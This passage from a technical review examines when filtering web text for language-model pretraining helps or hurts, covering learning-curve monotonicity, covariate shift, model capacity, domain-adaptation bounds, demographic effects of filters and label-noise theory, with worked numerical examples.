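Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, argue that many ordinary methods need no wrapper to be monotone. PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory gives upper limits on a model's error that hold with high probability. They turned these limits into a distribution of worst-case errors and proved that it improves whenever the sample grows. They conclude that minimising training error is monotone if the model family is limited enough for the theory to apply.

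That conclusion does not follow, because the error can rise while staying below a falling upper limit. Loog and colleagues had already made this point in 2019. The limit can leave a lot of room for such a rise. For a logic problem with ten yes-or-no variables and 25 examples, the limit that Li and colleagues use can't guarantee an error below 44%. Li and colleagues ran experiments on three small problems, and on the logic problem the average error fell in 96% of the steps. The theory does show that a rise must be temporary when training minimises the measure of success, because the error must end up near the lowest that the model family allows.

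### What free model size and good tuning remove

Peaking should not be a problem for a developer who can choose any model size and tune the weight decay. Adding parameters can move the peak, and tuning the weight decay can flatten it, as in the linear example. No theorem extends this to transformers, but neither fix depends on the details of the linear case.

Dipping, where more data from the same source makes a model worse, requires a model that cannot fully represent the data and a training loss that differs from the measure used to judge it. A larger model reduces the first problem, and judging the model by its loss on text from the same source removes the second. Judging it by benchmark accuracy brings the mismatch back, because pretraining does not minimise benchmark errors. A small model judged by its benchmark scores could therefore still get worse with more text, and no amount of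 extra training would fix it.

The temporary rises in test loss that Loog and colleagues found are harder to rule out. They can occur at any sample size, even when the model is trained and evaluated on the same loss, and regularisation can cause them. Greater capacity should make them smaller, because they come from patterns that the model can't represent together. But no finite transformer can represent exactly how people write, so the proofs for well-specified models don't apply.

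The closest evidence of this harm in language models concerns longer training rather than more data. Mohri and colleagues had tuned the weight decay, but a late rise in loss still stopped the 80-million-parameter model from catching up on the largest pool. They expect the same risk in any run of 100 or more epochs. They checked each model five times during training and kept the best version, which was nearly always the last except in some very long runs on little data. The rise doesn't affect L∗, but it can prevent a crossing point, so they treat any projected crossing point beyond 121.6 epochs, the longest they observed, as unreliable.

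This may be a tuning problem, since the weight decay in these runs was probably too weak. Nobody has repeated the very long runs on the raw pool with the much stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend.

A direct test would draw random samples of increasing size from one corpus, each containing the one before, and find L∗ for each by retuning model size, training length and weight decay. The sample sizes should be closely spaced and include some near the number of parameters. Yan and colleagues measured four times as many sample sizes as an earlier database did, and found nearly twice the share of ill-behaved learning curves. Each size would also need several independent samples, to distinguish a real rise in L∗ from chance.

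If loss fell and benchmark accuracy rose with each increase in corpus size, more data would not have made the model worse over that range, though performance could still decline at a larger size. If loss rose with more data and stayed higher after retuning, deleting pages at random could improve a language model.

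## Whether extra text of another kind hurts

Removing a filter brings back text unlike what the filter kept, such as spam, shopping pages and pages in other languages. For a model that will answer questions in English, most of this text is a covariate shift, because nothing in it contradicts the right answers. It can still raise the lowest loss the model can reach when the model has too little capacity to learn everything in the pool, or when it can't distinguish one kind of text from another.

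### What a small model leaves out

Mohri and colleagues prove the point about capacity for a very simple model. Inputs x and outputs y are lists of numbers, and the model predicts y by multiplying x by a matrix of rank r. The rank is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold, so it stands for capacity. Each example comes from one of k tasks, and task i makes up a share pᵢ of the examples. In task i, the output is a vector in a fixed direction uᵢ plus random noise. The vector's size depends on how far the input points in a direction vᵢ. Inputs from different tasks are at right angles to one another, so you can always tell which task an input belongs to.

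Let M⋆ be the sum of the matrices uᵢvᵢᵀ, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all examples. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of M⋆Σ^(1/2) measure the strength of the independent patterns in the data. With unlimited data, the lowest average squared error that a model of rank r can reach is

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

The best model fits the r strongest patterns and misses the others completely. Because the tasks' inputs don't overlap, fitting all the tasks at once is the same as approximating the single matrix M⋆Σ^(1/2). By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest singular values and drops the rest.

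Suppose three tasks have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each task's outputs have length one and are at right angles to the outputs of the other two. The squared singular values then equal the shares.

| Rank of the model | Average error above the noise | Error on the rarest task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

At rank 2, the average error is only 0.1, but all of it falls on the third and rarest task, where the model always predicts zero. If that task is the target, the model is useless, and more data from the same pool will not improve it. A filter that removes the second task solves the problem, because a rank-2 model can fit the two that remain. A filter that keeps 40% of the second task's examples also works. It lowers their weight from 0.2 to 0.08, below the third task's 0.1, so the best rank-2 model fits the third task instead. At rank 3, neither filter makes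 a difference.

The shares alone determine the order only because the tasks have equal strength. If the rarest task's output vectors were twice as long, its squared singular value would be 0.4, and a rank-2 model would leave out the second task instead. Tasks can also share capacity. If the first and third tasks had the same output direction, the squared singular values would be 0.8 and 0.2, and a rank-2 model could fit all three tasks.

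This result explains why extra text stops doing harm but not why it helps, since with unlimited data and enough rank the extra tasks make no difference to the target. The gains that Mohri and colleagues measured must come from limited data and from overlap between the discarded pages and the target, such as shared vocabulary and facts. They also point out that gradient descent finds the best solution in the linear model whenever r is at least k, but no such guarantee exists for transformers.

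### Telling the kinds apart

In the linear model, the tasks are already separate, but a transformer has to infer what kind of text it is processing. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much this matters in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained transformers on biographies of invented people, with and without junk text mixed in, and measured how much of the biographical knowledge the models could store. In one test, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, made up of biographies in the same style about 100 million other invented people.

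When the junk resembled the useful text in this way, capacity fell sharply unless the models trained for much longer. According to Ru and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found reductions of up to a factor of 20. Adding one special token to the start of every useful document restored much of the lost capacity. The models learned during training, without being told what the token meant, that documents carrying it were worth storing.

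In terms of the linear model, the token puts the useful text and the junk in separate directions. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. A developer could therefore keep every page and label it with its web address, which may give much of a filter's benefit without losing any text. However, their experiments used synthetic facts, and web addresses are a much less reliable guide to quality than a token that marks exactly the useful documents.

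### When plain training is the best method

The usual statistical remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the target than in the training data. A filter based only on inputs is a crude version of this, with weights of zero and one.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that such weighting is unnecessary when the model is well-specified. Plain maximum-likelihood training then has a loss on the target that exceeds the best possible by at most about

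Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of training examples. I_S measures how precisely a typical training example determines each parameter, and I_T measures how much the loss on the target depends on each parameter. The trace, Tr, adds up the ratios of the two.

In linear regression, suppose the training inputs have 100 coordinates, each centred on zero with a variance of one, and the target inputs have the same spread around a different centre. The trace is 100 plus the squared distance between the centres, so it is 100 with no shift, 200 at a distance of 10, and 1,000 at a distance of 30. Those shifted targets need two and ten times as much data for the same accuracy, but the excess loss still goes to zero as the data grows. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Weighting the examples,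 if anything, makes the estimate noisier.

This changes when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues proved that plain training can then settle on the wrong model however much data it has, while weighted training finds the right one. The rank-2 model with three tasks is an example. If the third task is the target, weighting its examples by ten and the others by zero removes all of the error, even though it discards nine-tenths of the data.

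Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately well-specified. If so, their theorem supports training on the unfiltered pool, but it applies only above a minimum number of examples. For linear regression, that minimum grows in proportion to the number of parameters when the shift is small, and with the cube of that number when the shift is very large. Mohri and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model had fewer than one token per parameter on the smallest pool. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work on kernel methods, a very flexible kind of model, in which plain training is provably not the best choice under some covariate shifts.

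### The disagreement that more data cannot remove

An older line of theory makes no assumption that the model family contains the truth. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, gave an upper limit on a model's loss on a target P when it trains on a different distribution Q. (This is Mehryar Mohri, not the Christopher Mohri who led the filtering study.) Let h be the trained model, and let h_P and h_Q be the best models in the family for the target and for the training data. Then the target loss of h is at most the sum of four terms:

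- the target loss of h_P, the best that the family can do;
- the average disagreement between h and h_Q on training inputs;
- the discrepancy between P and Q, which is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how much the two disagree on target inputs and on training inputs;
- the average disagreement between h_Q and h_P on target inputs.

More training data shrinks only the second term, by bringing h closer to h_Q. Under a covariate shift, the last term can be zero, because a model family with enough capacity contains a model that is right on both kinds of input. If the same input has different correct answers in the two distributions, no amount of capacity removes this term.

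*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) expresses the same idea with a number, λ, the smallest combined error on training and target data that any one model can achieve. The paper's example is sorting product reviews into positive and negative. Reviews of books and of kitchen appliances use different words, but one classifier that covers the positive and negative words from both would do well on both, so λ is small.

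They also considered a learner with some examples from the target and many from elsewhere, which is close to a developer's position. Examples from elsewhere reduce the error due to having little data but add a fixed bias. Once the learner has about d/A² target examples, the bias outweighs the benefit, and the limit is lowest when the learner ignores the other examples. Here d measures the capacity of the model family, and A is the total gap between the two sources, including λ. With values close to those in their review experiments (d = 1,601 and A = 0.715), the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that, by their analysis, even an infinite supply of other reviews would not help.

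Because the threshold is proportional to d, a model with more capacity can use off-target data for longer. The same pattern appeared in Mohri and colleagues' largest pool, where adding the discarded pages eventually helped the 1-billion-parameter model but never the 80-million-parameter one.

The resemblance is only rough, because these limits are very loose. For two of the review categories, the divergence term alone exceeded the 50% error of random guessing. A high upper limit can't prove that extra data does harm, since it only leaves that possibility open. The limits are also misleading about easily recognised junk. If a model can perfectly separate two kinds of text, the measured divergence is at its largest and the limit is at its highest, but in the linear model that separability is what makes junk harmless. The limits allow for a learner that has seen only one kind of text and so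 gives arbitrary answers on the other, whereas a model trained on the pool sees both.

### Error that falls and then rises

Extra data can help in small amounts and hurt in large ones. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, first showed this with a classifier that has a single input. Suppose the two classes in the target have averages of −5 and +5, both with a standard deviation of 10. The classifier estimates the two averages and puts its cut-off halfway between them, so the best cut-off is zero. The extra data has the same two classes, but every value is higher by 1.6, so its best cut-off is 1.6. With n target examples and m extra ones, the expected squared error of the cut-off is

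100/(n + m) + (1.6 m/(n + m))².

The first term is the variance, which falls with every example of either kind. The second is the squared bias from the shifted data. The table gives both for n = 100.

| Extra examples | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

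The first few extra examples always help in this model, because the variance falls faster than the bias grows. Above 64 extra examples, the classifier is worse than one trained on the target examples alone. With fewer than about 39 target examples, no amount of extra data would make the classifier worse than using none, because the variance from so small a sample exceeds any bias the extra data could add.

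This example isn't a pure covariate shift, because the best answers change as well. An input of 1 most probably belongs to the upper class in the target and to the lower class in the extra data. De Silva and colleagues' image experiments come closer to a pure shift. They trained small neural networks to tell birds from cats and added rotated images of birds and cats with correct labels. Slightly rotated images steadily lowered the error on upright ones. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, the error fell at first and then rose as they added more images. The same happened when they added heavily blurred pictures of frogs and horses, and when they added sketches to a task of recognising photographs.

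Lack of capacity is not an obvious explanation, since such networks can fit a few thousand images almost perfectly. De Silva and colleagues compared two networks of different sizes on three pairs of tasks, and both showed the same pattern on all three. They also tried the standard remedies of varying the training images, starting from a network already trained on other bird and cat pictures, and tuning the training settings on target images only. Error still rose as they added unrelated images of ships and trucks.

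Giving the target images more weight did work. With the best weight, adding more extra images no longer increased the error. That weight was never exactly one, so the extra images were always of some use. But weighting requires knowing which examples belong to the target. An imperfect filter can partly identify them, and a developer could use it to weight pages instead of deleting them.

Adding data from a different source does not always raise the error. When the target was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding pictures of the same classes from another collection (ImageNet) kept lowering the error, though more slowly than extra CIFAR-10 images did. Most of De Silva and colleagues' experiments used very few target examples, sometimes ten per class. With more target examples, the initial benefit of the extra data shrank or disappeared.

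The closest equivalent for language models is Mohri and colleagues' experiment with shuffled pages. Moderate amounts of these pages lowered the loss of the 330-million-parameter model, but the largest amount had not lowered it by the end of training. If longer training did not change that, the loss would follow the same curve as the image classifiers' error.

### The first word of a document

Even a very large model can't recognise what kind of text it is reading before it has read any. Mohri and colleagues measured the effect with a 330-million-parameter model trained on the pool plus twice as much shuffled text. This model had a lower average loss on whole Common Crawl documents than a model trained on the pool alone. Its advantage shrank as they measured the loss on shorter and shorter openings of the documents, and it disappeared on the first token.

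The reason is that both kinds of document begin with the same empty context, but the right predictions for the first word differ. Ordinary pages often start with a word such as "Home", and shuffled ones start with any word on the page. Suppose "Home" opens 5% of intact pages and 0.2% of shuffled ones. If one page in three is intact, the best prediction for the mixture is 1.8%. On an intact page that opens with "Home", the loss is then about 1.02 nats higher than it would be with a prediction of 5%. A larger model can't do better on the mixture, and Mohri and colleagues don't expect scale to remove the problem.

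However, the total extra loss is small for a model that has enough capacity to learn each kind of text perfectly and weights its predictions by how probable each kind is given the words so far. If a share q of the training documents is of the target kind, the model gives any target document at least q times the probability that a perfect specialist would, so its extra loss over the whole document is at most ln(1/q). For the pool with twice as much shuffled text, q is about one-third, so the extra loss is at most about 1.1 nats. Spread over the 1,024 tokens that these models read at a time, that is about 0.001 nats per token.

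The same calculation applies to ordinary filtering. Suppose the 2.1% of the pool that DCLM-Baseline keeps were the whole target and made up a similar share of documents. A model trained on everything, and large enough to separate the kinds, would then lose at most about 3.9 nats per document compared with a model trained only on the target. In a text of 1,024 tokens that is 0.004 nats per token, which is almost nothing, but the loss could be noticeable on a search query or a five-word headline. Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on opening tokens only for shuffled text, so its size on real web pages is unknown. Smaller models lose more because they can't learn each kind separately.

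### Whose text the filters remove

Whether discarded text belongs to the target also depends on whom the model will serve. The clean English texts that Mohri and colleagues used for testing would not show whether a model had lost knowledge about a dialect or a small community.

According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality classifiers that use Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit as reference text tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Filters also tend to remove minority dialects and languages with little text online, partly because language-identification programs are unreliable on them.

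Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how seven filters affect mentions of people. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl and matched the people named in them against a database built from Wikidata, an open collection of facts. They divided the roughly 128,000 mentions per sample by gender and by whether the person was Western or post-colonial, a category based on origin and ethnic group. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

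| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words, as used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier, as used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

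Filters for harmful content removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Among Western women, the most common occupation in the removed text was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full sample. The quality classifiers removed far more text, and they removed mentions of men more often. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions in the raw sample, 21.2% after filtering with the list of sexual words, and 24.7% after filtering with the classifier based on Reddit links. Quality classifiers are also poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Reddit links discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

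The method covers only people notable enough to have an entry in the database, where Westerners and men are over-represented. It also counts text about a group rather than text by its members.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis from named people to words for gender and regions of the world. It examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The gap between transgender and cisgender people was smaller and reversed for a list of slurs, which flagged 3.5% and 5.7% of the sentences about them, respectively. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these figures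 show which filter catches which text, not how often filters remove sentences about each group in general.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had marked a plain description of how doctors examine warts as toxic. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the share may be different for typical flagged text.

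Text by or about a small community is like the rarest task in the three-task example. The example suggests that only a large model trained on the unfiltered pool would learn it. A small model trained on the same pool would not, because it fits the more common patterns first. If a filter removed the text, no model could learn it, whatever its size. This is a prediction, because neither study of filters and groups trained a model.

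## When removing wrong answers helps in theory

Extra capacity can make unrelated text harmless, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers, because a larger model only reproduces the mixture of right and wrong answers more exactly. Mohri and colleagues use a simple model of how a language model answers to derive a condition for when removing wrong answers lowers the loss. Their analysis ignores the harm from having less data. Statisticians have studied that harm since the 1980s in work on label noise, meaning training examples with wrong answers.

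### A vote among similar examples

Mohri and colleagues assume that a large, well-trained model answers as if it held a weighted vote among its training examples. Each example has an input and an answer. A similarity function s, which is never negative, gives each example a weight that depends on how closely its input resembles the new one. The model's probability for an answer is then

P(answer) = (weight of the examples with that answer) / (weight of all examples).

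For the input "The capital of France is", a page containing that phrase has a large weight and a recipe has almost none. Spam and shopping pages hardly affect the result, so filtering them out makes almost no difference. Satirical pages affect it only to the extent that the model fails to tell them from sincere ones.

Suppose exactly one answer is correct. Let A be the weight of the examples that give it and B the weight of the examples that give any other answer. The model's probability for the correct answer equals that answer's prevalence, p = A/(A + B).

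Now apply a filter that keeps a share a of the weight A and a share b of the weight B. The probability becomes aA/(aA + bB). The KL divergence here is minus the logarithm of that probability, so the gain from filtering, the old divergence minus the new one, is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old:

gain = log [ (aA/(aA + bB)) / (A/(A + B)) ] = −log [ (aA + bB) / (a(A + B)) ].

The last fraction splits into two parts. One is A/(A + B), which is p. The other is b/a times B/(A + B), which is (1 − p)b/a. Writing R for b/a gives

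gain = −log(p + (1 − p)R).

R is the rate at which the filter keeps wrong examples divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. The expression in brackets is a weighted average of 1 and R, so when some relevant examples are wrong, filtering helps if and only if R is below 1. A perfect filter has R = 0 and gains −log p, which is the entire original divergence. The possible loss is unbounded because R can be arbitrarily large.

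| Correct before filtering (p) | R | Correct after filtering | Gain in nats | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 97.3% | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.470 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 30.8% | 1.124 | 2.303 |
| 90% | 3 | 75% | −0.182 | 0.105 |

The top row could describe a filter applied to 1,000 relevant documents, 900 of them right. If the filter keeps 80% of the right documents and 20% of the wrong ones, it leaves 720 right and 20 wrong. The gain from the same filter is six times as large when only half of the documents are right.

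The bottom row shows how a strict filter can do harm. Suppose the filter selects for polished prose, and most of the right documents are travel pages and forum posts, so it keeps 2% of them but 6% of the wrong ones. That leaves 18 of the 900 right documents and 6 of the 100 wrong ones, and the model's probability for the correct answer falls from 90% to 75%. Mohri and colleagues warn of this harm from filters that remove 99% of a corpus, because such a filter may delete nearly every correct document relevant to a question.

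A single filter also acts on many questions, and R differs between them. Suppose that on one question in a hundred, only 30% of the relevant documents are right and the filter has an R of 0.25. Filtering gains 0.744 nats on that question. Suppose that on the other 99, 90% of the relevant documents are right, but the filter keeps wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, with an R of 1.1. Filtering loses 0.010 nats on each of them, or 0.985 in total. The model ends up worse on average, despite the large improvement on the question where most documents were wrong.

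### Probabilities and best guesses

The formula measures the model's probabilities, and a filter can improve them a lot without changing which answer is most likely. Filtering divides the odds of the correct answer by R. If the relevant documents contain only one wrong answer, the correct answer is more likely than the wrong one after filtering when R is below p/(1 − p). At a prevalence of 90%, that threshold is 9, so the correct answer remains more likely even with the harmful filter in the bottom row. At a prevalence of 10%, the threshold is 0.11, so the wrong answer remains more likely after a filter with an R of 0.25.

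Whether this matters depends on how the model's output is selected. A model that gives the correct answer, "Paris", a probability of 90% is right every time if it always outputs its most probable answer, but only nine times in ten if it samples answers according to their probabilities.

Most words in ordinary prose have no single right continuation, and by the same algebra it is better not to filter in those cases. Suppose that after "My favourite colour is" people write "blue" 60% of the time and "green" 40% of the time, and the pool has the same proportions. The KL divergence is already zero. A filter that keeps pages with "blue" twice as often as pages with "green" changes the proportions to 75% and 25%, and the divergence rises to 0.054 nats. Any filter that shifts the proportions makes the model worse, even if the pages it keeps are well written.

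### What the vote leaves out

Deleting 99% of the documents at random would make a real model much worse, even though this filter has R = 1 and so does no harm according to the formula. The formula uses the same similarity function before and after filtering, but a real model has to learn from its data which sentences mean the same thing, and it would learn this much less well from a hundredth of the text.

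For the same reason, the formula doesn't quite describe the strict filters that Mohri and colleagues warn about. A strict filter doesn't change R if it removes right and wrong documents in equal proportion. But if it removes every relevant document of both kinds, R is undefined and the model would have to rely on less similar pages, so the filter would usually do worse than the formula implies.

The formula also leaves out model capacity. It describes a model large enough to weigh every example by its similarity to the question, so we can't use it to tell whether a small model would benefit more from a filter than a large one.

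### Random errors cost data

In the simplest model of label noise, each example has one of two labels, and each label is flipped independently with the same probability h, below one half. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that a learner can ignore such flips because they don't change the expected ranking of the available classifiers.

The reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of inputs. It disagrees with the noisy label when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

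e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h = h + (1 − 2h)e.

This rises with e, so the classifier that disagrees least with the noisy labels also makes the fewest errors on clean labels. With unlimited data, training on the noisy labels finds that classifier.

Label flips at rate h multiply the gap between two classifiers' measured error rates by 1 − 2h. At a flip rate of 20%, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels 23% and 26% of the time, so a gap of five points becomes a gap of three. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so flips increase the data needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2h)².

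| Labels flipped | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times |

No method can avoid this. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) gives a lower limit on how often a learner will pick the wrong one of two classifiers. An example on which the two disagree carries (1 − 2h) log((1 − h)/h) nats of information about which is right, where h is the flip rate. This is roughly 2(1 − 2h)² when h is close to one half. If the two disagree on 1% of inputs, any method will choose wrongly at least a quarter of the time in the worse of the two cases, given 60 examples at a flip rate of 20% or 616 examples at 40%.

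Collecting several labels for each example and taking the majority doesn't save labels either. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares two ways to use error-prone crowd workers. One trains on one noisy label per example. The other has enough workers label each example that the majority is almost certainly right, then trains on the majority labels. Both need about the same total number of labels, though voting needs slightly more.

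Unlike the voting formula, the factor (1 − 2h)² lets us roughly estimate the value of the data that a filter throws away. If n examples with error rate h are as useful as about n(1 − 2h)² clean ones, we can estimate the value of a filtered set from its size and remaining error rate. The table starts with 1,000 examples, 20% of them wrong.

| Filter | Right examples kept | Wrong examples kept | R | Worth in clean examples |
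|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 360 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0 | 800 |
| Lenient | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 529 |
| Harsh | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25 | 66 |
| Random half | 50% | 50% | 1 | 180 |

The lenient and the harsh filter have the same R, and the formula of Mohri and colleagues gives both a gain of 0.163 nats. However, the estimated value of the data rises by half with the lenient filter and falls by more than four-fifths with the harsh one. R alone is therefore not enough to judge a filter when data is limited.

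Experimenters can separate the two effects by also removing the same number of examples at random. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) does this for each method it tests for finding mislabelled examples in text classification. One method marks an example as wrong when a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different class. The random run shows the harm from having fewer examples, and the difference between the two runs is the benefit of choosing the right ones. How well the methods worked depended substantially on the size of the corpus and the initial share of wrong labels.

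With unlimited data, the two theories give different results for random errors because they use different measures. The formula is about loss, and by it a filter that removes some of the flipped labels always improves the model. The theory of label noise is about the model's first choice, and by it the best classifier is the same with or without the errors. If 20% of labels are flipped, a model learns to give the correct answer a probability of 80%. Its first choice is correct, but its KL divergence stays at 0.22 nats, and only cleaner data can lower it. Removing random errors is therefore advancement if the measure is loss, but only acceleration if the measure is the share of questions on which the model's first choice is right.

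### A filter trained on the noisy data itself

Random errors can also slow learning more than the share of good data suggests. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, studied models that learn to match images with captions. In their setting, a share q of the n pairs match, and the rest combine an image with a random, unrelated caption. The encoders that turn images and captions into comparable lists of numbers are linear, which makes exact analysis possible.

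Without a filter, the upper and lower limits on the error are both proportional to 1/(q√n), where n is the number of pairs and q is the fraction that match. Mismatched pairs reduce the signal by a factor of q but don't reduce the random fluctuations, so n mixed pairs are only as useful as q²n clean ones. A perfect filter would leave qn clean pairs. If 30% of the pairs match, the mixed data is as useful as clean data 9% of its size, while perfect filtering would leave 30%, more than three times as much.

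Pareek and colleagues then analysed a filter that needs no outside help. It trains a first model on all the pairs, scores each pair with that model, and trains again on the pairs that score well. When q is fairly large, the error is at most proportional to 1/√(qn), which matches perfect filtering up to a constant. When q is small, the upper bound on the error is proportional to 1/√n and no longer depends on q. This is possible because an image with the wrong caption still shows what images look like. A learner could work out the structure of images and the structure of captions separately, even if all the pairs were shuffled.

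The error goes to zero as n grows with or without filtering, so even this large benefit is only a faster decrease in error. The benefit also depends on the mismatches being random. If one false answer dominated the training data, the first model would learn that answer and then give high scores to the examples that repeat it.

### When the most common answer is wrong

The argument that a learner can ignore noise breaks down where the errors change which answer is most common. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how close a question is to that point with a number they call relative signal strength. It compares the lead of the top answer in the noisy data with its lead in the clean data:

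relative signal strength = smallest value, over all the other answers j, of (noisy lead over j) / (clean lead over j).

The lead over answer j is the probability of the most common answer minus the probability of j. Suppose the second of three answers is certainly right, and the noisy labels are 30%, 60% and 10%. Noise has shrunk the lead over the first answer from 1 to 0.3 and over the third from 1 to 0.5, so the relative signal strength is the smaller of the two ratios, 0.3. If noise had made the third answer the most common, the relative signal strength would be zero. With two answers and random flips at rate h, it is 1 − 2h, which is also the factor by which flips shrink the differences between classifiers.

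A distribution can be close to the truth in KL divergence and still be a poor guide to the best answer. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the true probabilities are 5%, 70% and 25%. One noisy version swaps the 5% and the 25%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.32 nats. Another changes the probabilities to 10%, 60% and 30%, which gives only 0.03. Yet the first version has slightly higher relative signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67, because the correct answer has a larger lead over the next most likely one.

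Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the relative signal strength exceeds some value κ on all but a share ε of inputs. They prove that with n noisy examples and K possible answers, no learning method can guarantee an error rate closer to the best possible than about

ε(K − 1)/K + c/(κ√n),

where c is a constant. Choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy examples, as if they were clean, comes within

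ε + c′√(V/n)/κ,

leaving out logarithmic factors. V measures the capacity of the model family, which must contain the best classifier for the noisy data. In both expressions more data removes the term with κ, and nothing removes the term with ε.

So in the worst case, ignoring the noise is nearly the best that any method can do with only the noisy examples. On the share ε of inputs, the data favours a wrong answer or barely favours the right one, and the learner cannot tell from the data which inputs those are. This limit does not apply to a filter that uses outside information, such as a trusted encyclopedia.

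Zhu and colleagues prove that when each question has a single certain answer, unlimited noisy data leads to the right answer on every input if and only if, for each possible correct answer, the noisy labels give that answer more often than any other. With ten possible answers, the labels can be wrong almost 90% of the time, provided the errors are spread evenly. In their simulations with randomly flipped labels, a small network that reads handwritten digits stayed close to its best accuracy until about 90% of the labels were wrong, and then collapsed.

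Noise changes the answer a model learns much more easily when the truth itself is uncertain. Only perfectly even noise is guaranteed to preserve the best answer for every possible distribution. Suppose the correct answer is X in 51% of cases and Y in 49%, and 5% of the X labels are changed to Y while no Y labels are changed to X. The share of X labels drops to about 48.5%, so a learner picks Y even with unlimited data.

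### Noise-ignorant training in practice

Zhu and colleagues point out that large neural networks work poorly when trained in the standard way on noisy labels, because they memorise the wrong labels. Their method instead takes a network that learned to represent images without any labels, and fits only a linear classifier to the noisy labels.

They tested this on CIFAR-10N, the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. In its worst version 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the mistakes changed the most likely label for at most 4% of the images. On this version, their linear classifier, which ignored the noise, identified 95.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.3% for the best specialised method. The linear classifier did better on the four cleaner versions, with 98.7% to 98.8% against 97.4% to 97.7%, and on a version with 100 classes,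 with 83.2% against 73.8%.

Some of that success comes from the quality of the pretrained network, which the specialised methods may not have had. The result also applies only partly to language models, because pretraining has no separate stage with clean features. A language model learns its representation of language and its answers to questions from the same pages.

### Errors that leave no trace

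Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, use a very small example to show why you can't identify the errors in noisy data from that data alone. The chance that a label is flipped can depend on both the input and the true label, and ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the flip rates for the two true labels at any input.

Their example has three inputs. At one the answer is always yes, at another always no. At the remaining input, call it b, two different worlds are possible. The numbers here are for ρ = 0.2:

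- In one world, the true answer at b is yes 55.6% of the time. One in ten of the yes labels turns into a no, and the no labels are intact.
- In the other, the true answer at b is no 55.6% of the time. One in ten of the no labels turns into a yes, and the yes labels are intact.

In both worlds, the labels at b are exactly half yes and half no, so a learner that sees only the labels can't distinguish the worlds and has to guess. Im and Grigas use this to prove that no method can guarantee an excess error below ρ/16, whatever the sample size.

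They also prove that plain training on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ with enough data, and conclude that this training is optimal up to a constant. The constant is large. At ρ = 0.2 the lower limit is 1.25% and the upper limit is 60%, and the upper limit is useless in practice. Still, the two limits together establish that the unavoidable error is proportional to the noise, and that methods for correcting the loss or the labels can't remove it without extra assumptions or some clean data.

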